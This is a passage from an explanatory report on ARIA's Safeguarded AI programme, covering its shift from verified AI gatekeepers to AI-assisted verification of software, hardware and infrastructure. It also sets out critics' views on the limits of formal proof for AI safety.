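The largest public attempt to develop these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* puts its budget at £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026 the current director, Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme has given up on timely international agreement about gatekeepers, which had become less likely, and now aims to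 make society more resilient by verifying important software, hardware and infrastructure.

The programme also moved £18 million from training AI systems for the task to building tools for formal modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) explains that the director at the time expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the required abilities soon, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant for the training work would succeed. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports a later interview in which Dalrymple, the programme's founding director, said that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable would probably not arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that controlling the harm was the next best thing.

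The revised programme still includes neural networks, but mostly as parts of systems such as a power-grid controller. One approach Ammann describes is to train a second network to find a certificate, such as a score that falls at every step until the grid reaches a stable state, much like the shrinking quantity in a liveness proof. The search doesn't have to be reliable, because a small trusted checker confirms the result. The certificate still depends on the formal model of the grid.

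ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Their targets range from code on millions of Android devices to systems that contain AI agents. The programme runs until the end of 2027, with cybersecurity as its first application.

Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that such software can replace work on the safety of AI itself. For some tasks, such as reading invoices in any layout, machine learning will continue to outperform any explicit program that people can write. He also argues that restricting AI to being a tool would not last, because a user can repeatedly ask the tool for the best next action and carry it out automatically. The invoice agent's harness runs this same loop.

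Critics of proof mostly granted its advocates' prediction that AI would soon make proofs much easier to produce, which recent progress supports. They doubted that AI would help as much with describing the world or deciding what counts as harm. Ammann partly accepts this, expecting that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, what people have to trust will increasingly be the specifications and the assumptions around them. Ammann's plan funds research on helping people write and check both.
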